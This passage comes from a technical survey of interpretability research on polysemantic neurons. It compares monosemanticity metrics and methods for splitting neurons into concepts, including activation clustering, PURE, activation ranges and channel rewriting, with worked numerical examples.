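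Those weaker activations can belong to a different concept. Neuron 136 in the network's last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dogs. A measure based only on its top examples would classify it as monosemantic. Weaker activations are also harder for people to interpret. Oikarinen and Weng cite a study by Zimmermann and colleagues in which people could often understand the very highest activations, but interpretation quickly became difficult when a larger part of the range was included.

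Another method tests a description of a neuron against the neuron's whole range of activations. A second network, the simulator, estimates how likely the described concept is to be present in each new image. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also computes this correlation over a full test set of 10,000 inputs.

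SIM@1, the version that Bağcı and colleagues use, allows only one concept per unit. One image-text network, similar to CLIP, helps choose the concept *c* that best explains the unit on training and validation images. A larger network then estimates the probability *P*(*c* | *x*) that each held-out image *x* contains it, and

SIM@1 = correlation between *a*(*x*) and *w* · *P*(*c* | *x*),

where *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation and *w* is a fitted weight. Oikarinen and Weng recommend using different networks for the two steps, because a network that misunderstood a concept when choosing it would repeat the mistake when testing it.

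A polysemantic unit can still correlate quite well with a single concept. Suppose lipsticks and boars each appear in 10% of images, never together, and a unit outputs 1 for either and 0 otherwise. A perfect lipstick detector would have a correlation of 0.67 with this unit. For *k* equally strong, rare concepts, the best possible score for a single concept is about 1/√*k*. In Oikarinen and Weng's tests on ResNet-50, the best earlier method for describing neurons with a single concept averaged 0.19, which would correspond to nearly 30 concepts per neuron if nothing else lowered the score. Variation in how strongly a neuron responds to the same concept, and simulator errors, probably explain much of the shortfall.

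SIM@1 also requires a concept to have a name. Oikarinen and Weng's larger list of candidates contains class labels, the annotations in Broden and 6,800 English nouns. A unit that detects a single texture whose name isn't on such a list may score as badly as a unit that detects several unrelated things. SIM@1 is therefore a poor test of whether a method finds concepts that match no label.

### Human and automated judges

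In an intruder test, a person sees several examples that activate a unit and one that does not, and tries to pick the odd one out. Success suggests that the activating examples have something visible in common, even if no one has named it.

A high score on this test doesn't guarantee that a unit's activating images have only one thing in common. Suppose a unit responds equally to lipsticks and boars, and a judge has to pick the odd one out from four of its activating images and an empty room. The room stands out if all four show the same thing. It also stands out if there are two lipsticks and two boars, since it is the only image without a partner. A careful judge has to guess only when there are three of one and one of the other, because two images are then odd. With images drawn at random, this happens half the time, so the judge would correctly pick the room 75% of the time even though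 the unit is polysemantic.

Bağcı and colleagues apply the test to text, with a language model as the judge. The model sees four passages that activate a unit and one intruder, so guessing would find the intruder one time in five. They also use a related test, in which a language model describes a unit and then uses the description to predict which new passages activate it. The results of both tests depended on how strongly a passage had to activate a unit to count as an example. When any activation above 1% of the unit's maximum counted, the units of some sparse autoencoders scored higher than those that DUNE produced. At a threshold of 25%, DUNE's units scored highest. Raising the threshold removes weak responses from the positive examples, which helps methods whose units respond weakly to many inputs.

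For images, Bağcı and colleagues ask three vision-language models to compare units in pairs. Each model sees a grid of nine top-activating images for each unit and chooses the more coherent unit. The prompt defines a coherent unit as one that captures "a single, nameable concept", such as an object, a colour or a texture, shared by most of the images. The models judge every pair again with the grids swapped, in case they favour one side, and the majority decides. Each method's rank depends on how many comparisons its units win.

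Because the prompt uses the word "most", a unit with six images of dogs and three of boats can pass as coherent, and nine images show even less of a unit's behaviour than 100. Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. In one comparison of 12 methods, two types of sparse autoencoder ranked third and fourth with win rates of 57.0% and 55.8%, but their 95% confidence intervals overlapped.

### Whose idea of similarity

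Any score based on embeddings depends on the network that produces them. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between pairs of images from a subset of ImageNet was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. CLIP's embeddings all point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated images have similar embeddings. Monosemanticity scores were also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

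An absolute clarity score should be compared with the score for arbitrary pairs of images. In Bağcı and colleagues' tests, the original neurons in a layer of DINOv2 had an average clarity of 0.60 according to CLIP, only modestly above the 0.52 that another study found for such pairs. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of CLIP and different sets of images.

Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs neither labels nor an outside network. For each image, they list which units of a sparse autoencoder are active, meaning above their average training activation. The similarity of two images is the number of units active for both, divided by the number active for at least one. If one image activates units for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates those for wings, beaks, feathers and water, they share three of the five units, so their similarity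 is 0.6. A unit's score is the average similarity between images that activate it.

With DINOv3, this score had a correlation above 0.75 with the monosemanticity score in 16 of 18 sparse autoencoders. Agreement varied more with CLIP. The new score is based on the assumption that a concept tends to appear alongside the same other concepts, as wings do with beaks. A unit that responded only to stripes might therefore get a low score, because stripes appear on things as different as zebras, shirts and road crossings.

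The C-Score compares images using the network's own activation vectors, so it doesn't depend on how another network measures similarity. This matters when the two networks give different results, as CLIP and an image classifier do for a neuron that responds to triangular shapes. But it favors methods that build their units in the same activation space. For example, a method might average a cluster of activation vectors and use the average as a unit's direction. If the vectors for the unit's top images all lie within 20 degrees of that direction, any two are at most 40 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is at least about 0.77, whatever the images depict.

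Bağcı and colleagues saw this effect when they compared DUNE with two methods that use cluster averages as directions. The averaging methods had higher C-Scores (80% and 79%, against 65% for DUNE), but DUNE scored higher on SIM@1 (34%, against 26% and 27%). The vision-language models also ranked DUNE's units higher, and they ranked one averaging method's units below units made by randomly splitting each neuron's weights, which had a C-Score of only 36%. A high C-Score is therefore weak evidence for a method of this kind unless the method also scores well on a measure from outside the space.

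### Faithfulness to the original network

A method could get nearly perfect coherence by keeping one unit that responds to koalas and discarding everything else the layer represents. Researchers therefore also measure faithfulness, which is how closely the new units reproduce the original network. One test rebuilds each activation value *a*ᵢ from the new units, giving *â*ᵢ, and computes

*R*² = 1 − Σ(*a*ᵢ − *â*ᵢ)² / Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)²,

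where *ā* is the average of the original values. An exact reconstruction has an *R*² of 1, or 100%. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a worse reconstruction gives a negative value.

*R*² gives most weight to the neurons that vary most. Suppose two neurons both average zero and have variances of 99 and 1. A reconstruction that copies the first neuron and always outputs zero for the second has an *R*² of 0.99, even if only the second distinguishes lipsticks from boars.

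A second test feeds the reconstruction into the rest of the network and measures how accurately the network still performs its task. This detects even small errors that affect the chosen task, but it can miss large ones that don't. In one of Bağcı and colleagues' image classifiers, a reconstruction with an *R*² of 67% reduced accuracy from 85.1% to 84.9%. In DINOv2, the same method had an *R*² of 57% and reduced accuracy from 84.3% to 78.3%. For language models, they compare the probabilities that the original and altered networks assign to the next token, using the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

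Faithfulness alone is also easy to achieve. The original neurons reproduce the layer perfectly, and so does a random split of each neuron's weights into parts that add up to the original. In DINOv2, such a split left the C-Score at 36%, the same as for the original neurons.

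## Splitting a neuron by clustering the inputs that activate it

A researcher can separate a neuron's concepts without labels by sorting the inputs that activate it into groups of similar inputs. If a neuron's top-activating images fall into a group of lipsticks and a group of boars, the researcher can treat the neuron as two "virtual" neurons and examine each group on its own. This split leaves the network unchanged.

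*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) used an early version of this idea to improve feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise a neuron's value. If the neuron responds to several things, the result is often a jumble of them. Nguyen and colleagues collected images that activate a neuron, reduced each image's activation vector to two numbers, and grouped the images with k-means, usually into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest the centre and started the visualisation from that average. The output neuron for "grocery store" yielded separate pictures of rows of fruit and of a shop front. Those are different views of one class, but the method also works on neurons in the middle of the network. The method doesn't show how many things a neuron responds to, because the user sets the number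 of clusters.

### Clustering activation vectors

O'Mahony and colleagues developed a method that estimates the number of clusters and turns each cluster into a direction. It has five steps:

1. Run the dataset through the network and record each image's activation vector at one layer. In a convolutional layer, average each channel over all image positions, so that every image has one number per channel.
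2. Choose a neuron and keep the *N* images that activate it most.
3. Measure the Euclidean distance between the activation vectors of these images. Starting with each image as its own cluster, keep merging the closest clusters until the next merge would exceed a distance threshold, *d*ₘₐₓ. This is agglomerative clustering, and it gives the number of clusters, *C*.
4. Run k-means with *C* clusters. Remove images that are far from the rest of their cluster, then remove any cluster with fewer than five images.
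5. Average the activation vectors in each remaining cluster and scale the average to length one.

The method uses agglomerative clustering because it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance, and k-means because it gives each cluster a centre, which makes outliers easy to find.

In step 3, O'Mahony and colleagues use Ward's rule, which merges the two clusters that add least to the total squared distance between images and their cluster centres. If the clusters have *n*₁ and *n*₂ images and their centres are a distance *d* apart, merging them adds

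*n*₁*n*₂*d*² / (*n*₁ + *n*₂).

The result depends on the sizes of the clusters and on how different they are. Merging two clusters of 50 images adds 25*d*², but merging a cluster of 3 with a cluster of 97 at the same distance adds only 2.9*d*². A rare concept is therefore more likely to be merged into another cluster than a common one that is just as distinct.

O'Mahony and colleagues tested the method on Inception V3, an image classifier, using 130 random images from each ImageNet class. They chose a layer near the end of the network with 2,048 channels, and set *N* to 100 and *d*ₘₐₓ to 15. Neuron 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and three of its top images showed net-like patterns. The procedure found three clusters, then removed the cluster of nets because it had fewer than five images. Removing outliers left 52 of the 100 images, so the two final directions describe only about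 half of the neuron's top images.

When O'Mahony and colleagues looked for the images with the largest dot product along each direction, they found apples for one and sports for the other. Feature visualisation produced a round shape with a hollow for the stem for the apple direction, and large green areas like playing fields for the sports direction. It produced nothing recognisable for the original neuron.

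Even when the clusters are correct, a direction made by taking a plain average can respond to both concepts, because nothing is subtracted from the average. In the earlier table of nine photos, the lipstick photos average (4, 2), which becomes (0.89, 0.45) after scaling to length 1. The boar photo at (4, 4) scores 5.37 along this direction, higher than two of the three lipstick photos. With 2,048 neurons instead of two, the averages can differ in many more ways, which probably explains why the directions for neuron 35 worked well.

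Eight people, three of them experts in the field, judged concepts from the first eight neurons in the layer, which prevented cherry-picking. All eight correctly answered four questions that asked them to find an intruder among images that activated the same concept vector. They also agreed with the given label for a set of images 97% of the time. The only objection came from an expert who preferred "sinusoidal" to "curvy". These results suggest that the concept vectors are coherent, but the questions covered few concepts and did not compare them with the unsplit neurons.

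O'Mahony and colleagues also report that the images in a cluster have a much higher cosine similarity with the cluster's direction than with the neuron's own axis. This is weak evidence of separation, because the cluster's direction is an average, and an average tends to be close to the vectors used to compute it. Neuron 16 showed the same increase, even though they consider it monosemantic because it responds to elliptical shapes.

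### Why whole-image activations mislead

An activation vector describes everything the layer detects in an image, including things that don't affect the neuron under study. Suppose a neuron responds to lipstick and boars, as before, and its layer also has neurons for cosmetics, animals, trees and white backgrounds. The activation vectors below list the neuron's own value, then the values of those four neurons. The contribution vectors list what the neuron receives from upstream units for glossy surfaces, red, fur, snouts and trees. The weight from the tree unit is zero.

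| Photo | Activation vector | Contribution vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick, white background | (3, 1, 0, 0, 4) | (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Lipstick, forest | (3, 1, 0, 4, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Boar, white background | (3, 0, 1, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 1, 2, 0) |
| Boar, forest | (3, 0, 1, 4, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 2, 0) |

The activation vectors of the two lipstick photos are 5.66 apart, while those of the lipstick and the boar on white backgrounds are only 1.41 apart. Clustering the activation vectors would therefore sort the photos by background. Clustering the contribution vectors would sort them correctly, because multiplying by the neuron's weights removes activations that don't affect the neuron.

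Dreyer and colleagues found that neuron 1028 in the image classifier ResNet-101 responds to vegetation on the horizon, which usually takes up a small part of the picture. The photos that activate it also contain airplanes or boats, which make their activation vectors differ more than they should.

The opposite error occurs when images resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Photos of the same class share many features, so their activation vectors are close together even if the neuron detects different things in them.

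Clustering smaller parts of the input reduces both problems. For convolutional layers, Nguyen and colleagues used the activation vector at a single image position, which leaves out an airplane elsewhere in the photo. For text, *NeuronScope* (2026) splits the passages that activate a neuron into short segments and clusters the segments by meaning. For one neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the segments formed several well-separated clusters. But even a small part of an input can contain features that the neuron ignores, and neither method uses the neuron's weights to remove them.

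### Clustering contribution vectors

PURE, the method that Dreyer and colleagues proposed, assumes that each concept reaches a neuron through its own circuit. It therefore groups images by which upstream units drove the neuron. For neuron *k* and an image, the attribution to upstream unit *i* is

*R*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ · ∂*a*ₖ/∂*a*ᵢ,

where *a*ᵢ is the upstream unit's activation and the derivative is how fast the neuron's value rises as *a*ᵢ rises. If the neuron is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, and its value is positive, the derivative is just the weight *w*ᵢ. The attribution is then *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, so the list of attributions is the contribution vector. If there are other operations between the two layers, the derivative takes them into account too.

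PURE computes this list for the neuron's 100 top-activating images and clusters the lists with k-means. The centre of each cluster, or centroid, represents one virtual neuron. For a new image, PURE computes the list of contributions and picks the virtual neuron with the nearest centroid as the one the image activates.

In the example, the centroids are (2, 1, 0, 0, 0) for lipstick and (0, 0, 1, 2, 0) for boars. A photo of a fur coat might produce (0, 0, 3, 0, 0), which gives the neuron the same value of 3. This vector is 3.74 from the lipstick centroid and 2.83 from the boar centroid. PURE assigns every input to the group with the nearest centroid, even when the input belongs to neither group, so it would assign the coat to the boars.

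Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the penultimate layers of ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, using images from the ImageNet test set. PURE separated lipsticks from boars for ResNet-50's neuron 1929, printed letters from orcas for neuron 1381, and badgers from hot dogs with ketchup and mustard for another neuron.

To compare methods, Dreyer and colleagues split the images that activate each neuron into two groups and measured the CLIP distances within and between groups. PURE's groups were tighter and further apart than those from clustering activation vectors. They were almost as well separated as groups made by clustering the DINOv2 embeddings of the cropped images, which served as an approximate upper limit. PURE also did better than activation clustering in all three networks and with three, four or five groups. However, the activation clustering used a fixed number of k-means clusters,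 so the comparison did not test O'Mahony and colleagues' full procedure, which includes a threshold and outlier removal.

Dreyer and colleagues explained the advantage with a further experiment, which checked whether pairs of a neuron's top images that were close together in CLIP were also close together by each method. Distances between contribution vectors correlated considerably more strongly with CLIP distances than distances between activation vectors did. DINOv2 and CLIP analysed only the relevant crop of each image, whereas PURE worked on the full image and relied largely on the neuron's weights to pick out the relevant content.

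*Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (Foote, 2024) presents nearly the same method for GPT2-small, a 12-layer language model. Foote multiplied the vector that a neuron receives by the neuron's weights, entry by entry, and clustered the results by cosine distance. Without the multiplication, the median distance was 0.31 within clusters and 0.63 between them. With it, the distances were 0.21 and 0.73. This is limited evidence of improvement, because each pair of distances comes from a different space, and changing the space can change distances without making the groups more meaningful. Dreyer and colleagues avoided this problem by judging both methods with the same outside network.

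### How many neurons benefit

Splitting makes little difference to most neurons. When Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP embeddings to search a ResNet-50 layer for polysemantic neurons, splitting clearly increased visual similarity for a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons and increased it less for the rest. This count measures how many neurons have top images that fall into two visually distinct groups, but it doesn't show that PURE would separate all of these neurons correctly.

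Increasing the number of groups made the images within each group more similar, but often made the groups more similar to each other too. Dreyer and colleagues take this as another sign that most neurons in the layer are fairly monosemantic.

By contrast, O'Mahony and colleagues found some polysemanticity in most of the Inception V3 neurons they analysed. The two studies used different networks and different criteria. O'Mahony and colleagues could count a neuron as polysemantic if its images formed two related groups, such as coral and scuba divers, while Dreyer and colleagues looked for unusually large gaps between groups. A count of polysemantic neurons is therefore hard to interpret without the criterion used.

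### When one class dominates the clusters

Both methods can go wrong when many of a neuron's top images belong to the same class. Dreyer and colleagues give four examples from ResNet-50 in which activation clustering put the images from the dominant class in one cluster and all the other images in the second. The dominant classes were custard apples, shoji (Japanese paper screens), lacewings (insects) and buckeyes (nuts).

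The formula for merging clusters shows why this happens. Suppose a neuron's top images include 60 lacewings and 20 images each of two other things, and the three groups are equally far apart. To make two clusters, k-means has to merge two of the groups. Merging the two small groups adds 10*d*² to the total squared distance, while merging a small group with the lacewings adds 15*d*². K-means minimizes this total, so it keeps the lacewings separate and puts the two unrelated things in the same cluster.

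Using contribution vectors doesn't always help. PURE had the same problem with the lacewing and buckeye neurons because images of the same class had nearly identical contribution vectors. A neuron's weights remove features that it ignores, but photos of lacewings may still activate the neuron through almost the same upstream units in almost the same proportions. The lacewings could then form their own cluster even if the neuron detected a single pattern that they share with other objects, so the method can sort images by class without using class labels.

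Activation clustering can also fail when a neuron's top images are too dissimilar. Most of the top images for neuron 1147 came from different classes, so their activation vectors were far apart and the clusters were noisy.

A split that disagrees with CLIP may still be valid. Neuron 271 seems to detect triangular shapes, which appear in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP separates the dogs from the windmills, while PURE groups the images by what drives the neuron. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether a good split should follow visual differences or the distinctions the network makes. The network's distinctions seem more relevant for explaining the network, so agreement with CLIP can't be the only measure of success.

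### Splitting a neuron by its activation ranges

Another way to divide a neuron's inputs is by how strongly they activate it. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) clusters a neuron's nonzero activations into ranges, from weak to strong. For each range, it searches for a logical formula, such as "cat OR dog", whose annotated regions best match the places where the neuron's activation falls in that range. Its main argument is that changing the activation threshold changes the explanation, so a description based only on the highest activations is incomplete.

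Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, apply the idea to language models with a method called NeuronLens. It requires inputs with labels, such as news articles sorted by topic. For each neuron and each label, NeuronLens computes the average activation *μ* and the standard deviation *σ*, and assigns the label the range

[*μ* − 2.5*σ*, *μ* + 2.5*σ*].

If the values follow a bell curve, as Haider and colleagues found that they roughly do, this range covers about 99% of them.

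To test whether the network uses the ranges, Haider and colleagues tried to erase one label at a time. They either set a large share of the neurons to zero for every input, or set each of those neurons to zero only when its value was in the label's range. An ideal intervention would greatly reduce the network's accuracy on the target label without changing its accuracy on the others. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on DBPedia-14, a dataset of texts in 14 categories.

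| Model | Target label, whole neurons | Other labels, whole neurons | Target label, ranges | Other labels, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −2.8 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

In GPT-2, masking ranges erased the target almost as well as masking whole neurons and did far less damage to the other labels. In Llama, the damage was smaller than with whole neurons but still severe. BERT's accuracy barely changed with either method. The benefit for the other labels was smaller on two further datasets, covering news topics and emotions. Masking ranges also harmed Llama's general ability to predict text less. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to about 8 with ranges and to about 12 with whole neurons.

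Overlapping ranges would explain the severe damage in Llama. If two labels have bell curves of equal width and their averages are four standard deviations apart, only 7% of one label's values fall in the other's range. If the averages are one standard deviation apart, 93% do, and erasing one label erases most of the other. Haider and colleagues found limited overlap in the neurons that respond most strongly to a label, but more in other neurons, and complete overlap in some of those. In GPT-2, the labels overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

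Other evidence suggests that overlap is common. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) describes earlier work in which the categories that activate a neuron were spread across the same activation levels instead of occupying separate ones. Higher levels contained more uniform inputs, but each still included more than one category.

Ranges can't separate concepts that activate a neuron equally. The lipstick and the boar in the example both give the neuron a value of 3, so they always fall in the same range. NeuronLens also can't discover a concept that nobody has labelled. But a range is easy to compute and act on, since checking whether a value falls in it requires no clustering or information about upstream units.

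### Choosing the number of groups

In all of the clustering methods, the number of concepts found depends on the user's settings. In O'Mahony and colleagues' method, it depends on the threshold *d*ₘₐₓ, which the user has to adjust for each layer. Neuron 1 in Inception V3 responds to underwater scenes. With a threshold between about 14 and 17, it has two clusters, one of general underwater scenes such as coral and one of scuba divers. Above 17, it has only one. Neuron 35 has separate clusters for apples and sports over a much wider range, at any threshold up to about 28.

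O'Mahony and colleagues treat the threshold as a way to choose how fine the concepts should be, and suggest that concepts may vary continuously rather than being separate units. That is reasonable for coral and scuba divers, which are related. But it also means that finding "two concepts" depends partly on the threshold, so it would be more informative to report the range of thresholds over which the split persists than a single number.

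PURE requires choosing the number of groups in advance. Dreyer and colleagues mostly used two, which was too few for some neurons. Neurons 141 and 1177 in ResNet-50 each seem to respond to three concepts, so at least one of the two virtual neurons is still polysemantic. Two is too many for a monosemantic neuron, because k-means then divides a single concept into two groups.

Rare concepts are easy to miss under any setting. Foote found a neuron in GPT2-small with two behaviours, one almost 50 times as frequent as the other. A typical sample of 100 examples would contain about two of the rarer behaviour, and a rule that removes clusters of fewer than five would discard them. The three net-like images for neuron 35 may have been outliers or examples of a real third concept. To catch more of this variety, Foote used examples that reached at least 75% of a neuron's maximum activation, instead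 of only the strongest.

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, propose an index for checking whether a neuron's clusters are real. The index multiplies scores for how well the clusters separate, how closely they match labelled categories, and how different their meanings are according to CLIP. They calibrate each score against a null, the result expected if there were no real pattern, because k-means divides data into clusters even when no such pattern exists. But since the scores are multiplied, clusters that match no label tend to get a low index even when they are clearly separate.

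### What a virtual split cannot do

Bağcı and colleagues describe the methods of O'Mahony and Dreyer as lossless but not explicit, because neither adds units to the network that a researcher can inspect and modify. They conclude that feature visualisation and steering, which means changing a network's behaviour by altering its activations, can't be applied directly. This conclusion is too strict for O'Mahony and colleagues' method, because they did visualise their directions, and a researcher could steer along a direction by adding it to the activation vector. However, the directions for apples and sports involve all 2,048 neurons and do not add up to neuron 35, so removing the apple direction from the activation vectors would also alter many other neurons.

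The objection applies more fully to PURE, whose virtual neurons are only centroids. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer et al., 2025) points out that PURE can classify which concept is active, but does so outside the network, which makes feature visualisation difficult or impossible. Visualisation works by increasing a value, and a virtual neuron has no value of its own.

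Setting the neuron to zero whenever PURE assigns an input to one concept's group fails to switch off that concept alone when both concepts are present. A photo of a lipstick beside a boar might produce the contribution vector (2, 1, 1, 2, 0), giving the neuron a value of 6. The vector is equally far (2.24) from both centroids, so the assignment is arbitrary, and setting the neuron to zero would remove both the lipstick and the boar. Removing only the boar requires a separate unit for each concept, each contributing 3 to the total.

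## Splitting a channel by class labels

Hesse and colleagues give each concept its own channel in the network, which a researcher can visualise or switch off. They identify the concepts with class labels instead of clusters. If a channel helps the network recognise both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and different upstream channels drive it in each case, they treat it as a clock detector and a cauliflower detector that share one value. They then rewrite the channel's incoming weights to separate the two. The method works on a trained network without further training and aims to leave the network's output unchanged.

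### Finding channels that matter to two classes

The first step finds channels that the network relies on for more than one class. For an image *x* and its class, let *A*ᵢ(*x*) be the attribution of channel *i* to the class score. This is the channel's activation multiplied by the rate at which the score rises with it, added up over all image positions. The relative attribution of channel *c* is its share of the total for the layer,

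*r*(*x*) = *A*_c(*x*) / Σ *A*ᵢ(*x*).

A channel is relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of an image's total attribution for more than 75% of the class's training images. For example, if the attributions for a photo of a clock add up to 20 and the channel supplies 0.8, its share is 4%, so the photo counts towards the 75%.

This rule is strict. Hesse and colleagues studied a layer with 2,048 channels, so an equal share would be about 0.05%, and 3% is roughly 60 times that. If no attributions are negative, at most 33 channels can pass on any one image. The rule also excludes whatever a channel detects in only half of a class's photos.

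A channel that is relevant to two or more classes is a candidate for splitting, but it may represent only one concept. For example, a channel that detects floppy ears could be relevant to several dog breeds without being polysemantic.

### One shared concept or two

To tell these cases apart, Hesse and colleagues look at the preceding layer. Like PURE, their method assumes that different concepts reach the channel through different upstream channels, and they expect a single concept to use similar ones whichever class it appears in. But instead of clustering the contribution vectors of individual images, they average the vectors over each class's training images, and call the result the average relevance vector. The channel counts as polysemantic if the average relevance vectors of two classes, *u* and *v*, have a low cosine similarity:

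*u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|) < *γ*, with *γ* = 0.5.

Suppose a channel receives input from three upstream channels with weights (2, 1.5, 0.5). Clock photos activate the upstream channels at (1, 0, 0.4) and cauliflower photos at (0, 1.2, 0.4). If every photo in a class produces the same activations, the average relevance vectors are (2, 0, 0.2) for clocks and (0, 1.8, 0.2) for cauliflowers. Their cosine similarity is 0.01, so the channel is clearly polysemantic by this definition.

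Hesse and colleagues used WordNet to choose *γ*. WordNet arranges words in a hierarchy, and its path similarity falls as the number of steps between two words grows, so two breeds of dog score higher than a clock and a cauliflower. For every pair of classes that shared a relevant channel, the researchers plotted the WordNet similarity of the labels against the cosine similarity of the average relevance vectors. Almost all pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.5 had very low WordNet similarity. The researchers therefore set *γ* to 0.5, to catch many channels while leaving out most of those that respond to something both classes share.

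WordNet is an imperfect guide here because it measures how closely the meanings of two labels are related, while Hesse and colleagues need to know whether the classes look alike. A toy windmill and a dog are far apart in WordNet, but a channel in an earlier example seems to detect triangular shapes in both. Most pairs of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are unrelated, so low WordNet similarity would be common on either side of any threshold. The useful evidence is therefore the difference in WordNet similarity between pairs below 0.5 and pairs above it. Hesse and colleagues describe the two measures as associated, but they don't give a correlation coefficient.

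A small change in the shared input can also change whether a channel counts as monosemantic. In the example, the third upstream channel contributes 0.2 for both classes. If it contributed 1.8, the cosine similarity would be 0.47, and at 2 it would be 0.53. The downstream channel would count as monosemantic at 2 but not at 1.8, although its first two inputs would still respond to entirely different things.

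Averaging over a class can also hide polysemanticity. Suppose a channel responds to fur through one upstream channel and to grass through another, with contribution vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2). If half the dog photos show mainly fur and half mainly grass, and the same is true of the sheep photos, both classes average (1, 1). Their cosine similarity is 1, so the method would miss the mixture. It could also wrongly classify a general wheel detector as polysemantic if that channel combines separate upstream channels for bus wheels and bicycle wheels.

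Hesse and colleagues handpicked all three thresholds (0.03, 75% and 0.5), and they say the right values depend on whether a user would rather find more channels or make fewer false detections. Gupta and Kumar, who also study channels in ResNet-50, instead compare a score with what chance would produce. They test whether a channel's clusters match class labels by shuffling the cluster assignments 20 times and recomputing the match each time.

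This kind of calibration still requires judgment. Shuffling photos between two classes would show whether the classes drive a channel differently, but not how large the difference has to be before they count as two concepts. Two breeds of dog might also drive the channel differently. The result also depends on the choice of null. Gupta and Kumar use randomly rotated copies of the image embeddings as the baseline for their score of how well the clusters separate. Rotation leaves every distance and angle unchanged, so the copies contain the same clusters and don't provide a useful baseline.

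### Rewriting the channel

Hesse and colleagues insert a new layer between the preceding layer and the one containing the polysemantic channel. The new layer computes what the old one did, except that it has three channels in place of the polysemantic one. The first two are for the two concepts, and each passes its value to the original channel with a weight of 1. The third is a residual channel, which passes its value with a weight of −1. The other channels pass through unchanged.

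The three new channels start with copies of the original incoming weights. The method then decides which concept each connection belongs to, by comparing the average contributions *u*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ that upstream channel *i* makes for the two classes. The connection belongs to the second concept if

*ρ* *v*ᵢ > *u*ᵢ,

where *ρ* is a number between 0 and 1, and to the first concept if *ρ* *u*ᵢ > *v*ᵢ. A smaller *ρ* usually requires a larger difference between the classes. The first new channel loses the connections that belong to the second concept, and the second loses those that belong to the first. The residual keeps only the connections that belong to neither.

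With *ρ* = 0.5, the first connection in the example belongs to the clock, because 0.5 × 2 is greater than 0. The second belongs to the cauliflower, because 0.5 × 1.8 is greater than 0. The third contributes 0.2 to each class, so it belongs to neither. The table shows the resulting weights and values, including those for a photo of a clock beside a cauliflower, which activates the upstream channels at (1, 1.2, 0.4).

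| Channel | Weights | Clock photo | Cauliflower photo | Photo of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1.5, 0.5) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Clock | (2, 0, 0.5) | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Cauliflower | (0, 1.5, 0.5) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Residual | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Adding the clock and cauliflower channels counts the shared connection twice, and subtracting the residual removes the extra copy. This gives 2.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 2.2 for the clock photo and 2.2 + 2.0 − 0.2 = 4.0 for the photo of both.

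The same holds for every input. Let *P* be the total contribution from the connections that belong to the first concept, *Q* the total from those that belong to the second, and *R* the total from the rest. With the constant *b*, the original value before the nonlinearity is *z* = *b* + *P* + *Q* + *R*. If each new channel keeps the constant, their values are

*z*₁ = *b* + *P* + *R*,

*z*₂ = *b* + *Q* + *R*,

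*z*₃ = *b* + *R*,

and therefore

*z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₃ = *b* + *P* + *Q* + *R* = *z*.

The proof holds even if the labels or thresholds are poorly chosen. A poor choice makes the channels hard to interpret, but it cannot change the output.

The proof holds only if the nonlinearity comes after the sum. If a ReLU changed *z*₂ from −0.1 to 0 before the addition, the total would be 0.1 too high.

It also requires that no connection belongs to both concepts. This is guaranteed when the average contributions are positive, but not when they are negative, which happens when an upstream channel has a negative weight. Suppose a fourth upstream channel contributes −0.3 for both classes. With *ρ* = 0.5, −0.15 is greater than −0.3, so the connection meets both conditions, and the rule, applied literally, deletes it from all three new channels. For the clock photo, the original channel would have a value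 of 1.9, but the new ones would add up to 2.2. The method has to treat such a connection as shared to keep the output exact.

The user does not have to set *ρ*. For each channel, Hesse and colleagues choose the value that makes the two new channels most selective on the training images. They maximise

average of |*z*₁| / |*z*₂| over images of the first class + average of |*z*₂| / |*z*₁| over images of the second class,

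where each absolute value is added up over the image positions. In the example, this gives 2.2/0.2 + 2.0/0.2 = 21. An average of ratios is sensitive to images on which the wrong channel is almost silent. If 99 images have a ratio of 2 and one has a ratio of 1,000, the average is about 12, so a few such images could determine which *ρ* the method chooses.

### Switching off one concept

Because each concept has its own channel, a researcher can remove the cauliflower from the photo of both while keeping the clock. Setting the cauliflower channel to the residual's value, 0.2, leaves 2.2 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 2.2, which matches the clock channel. Setting it to 0 leaves 2.2 + 0 − 0.2 = 2.0, which is too low because the residual still subtracts the shared part.

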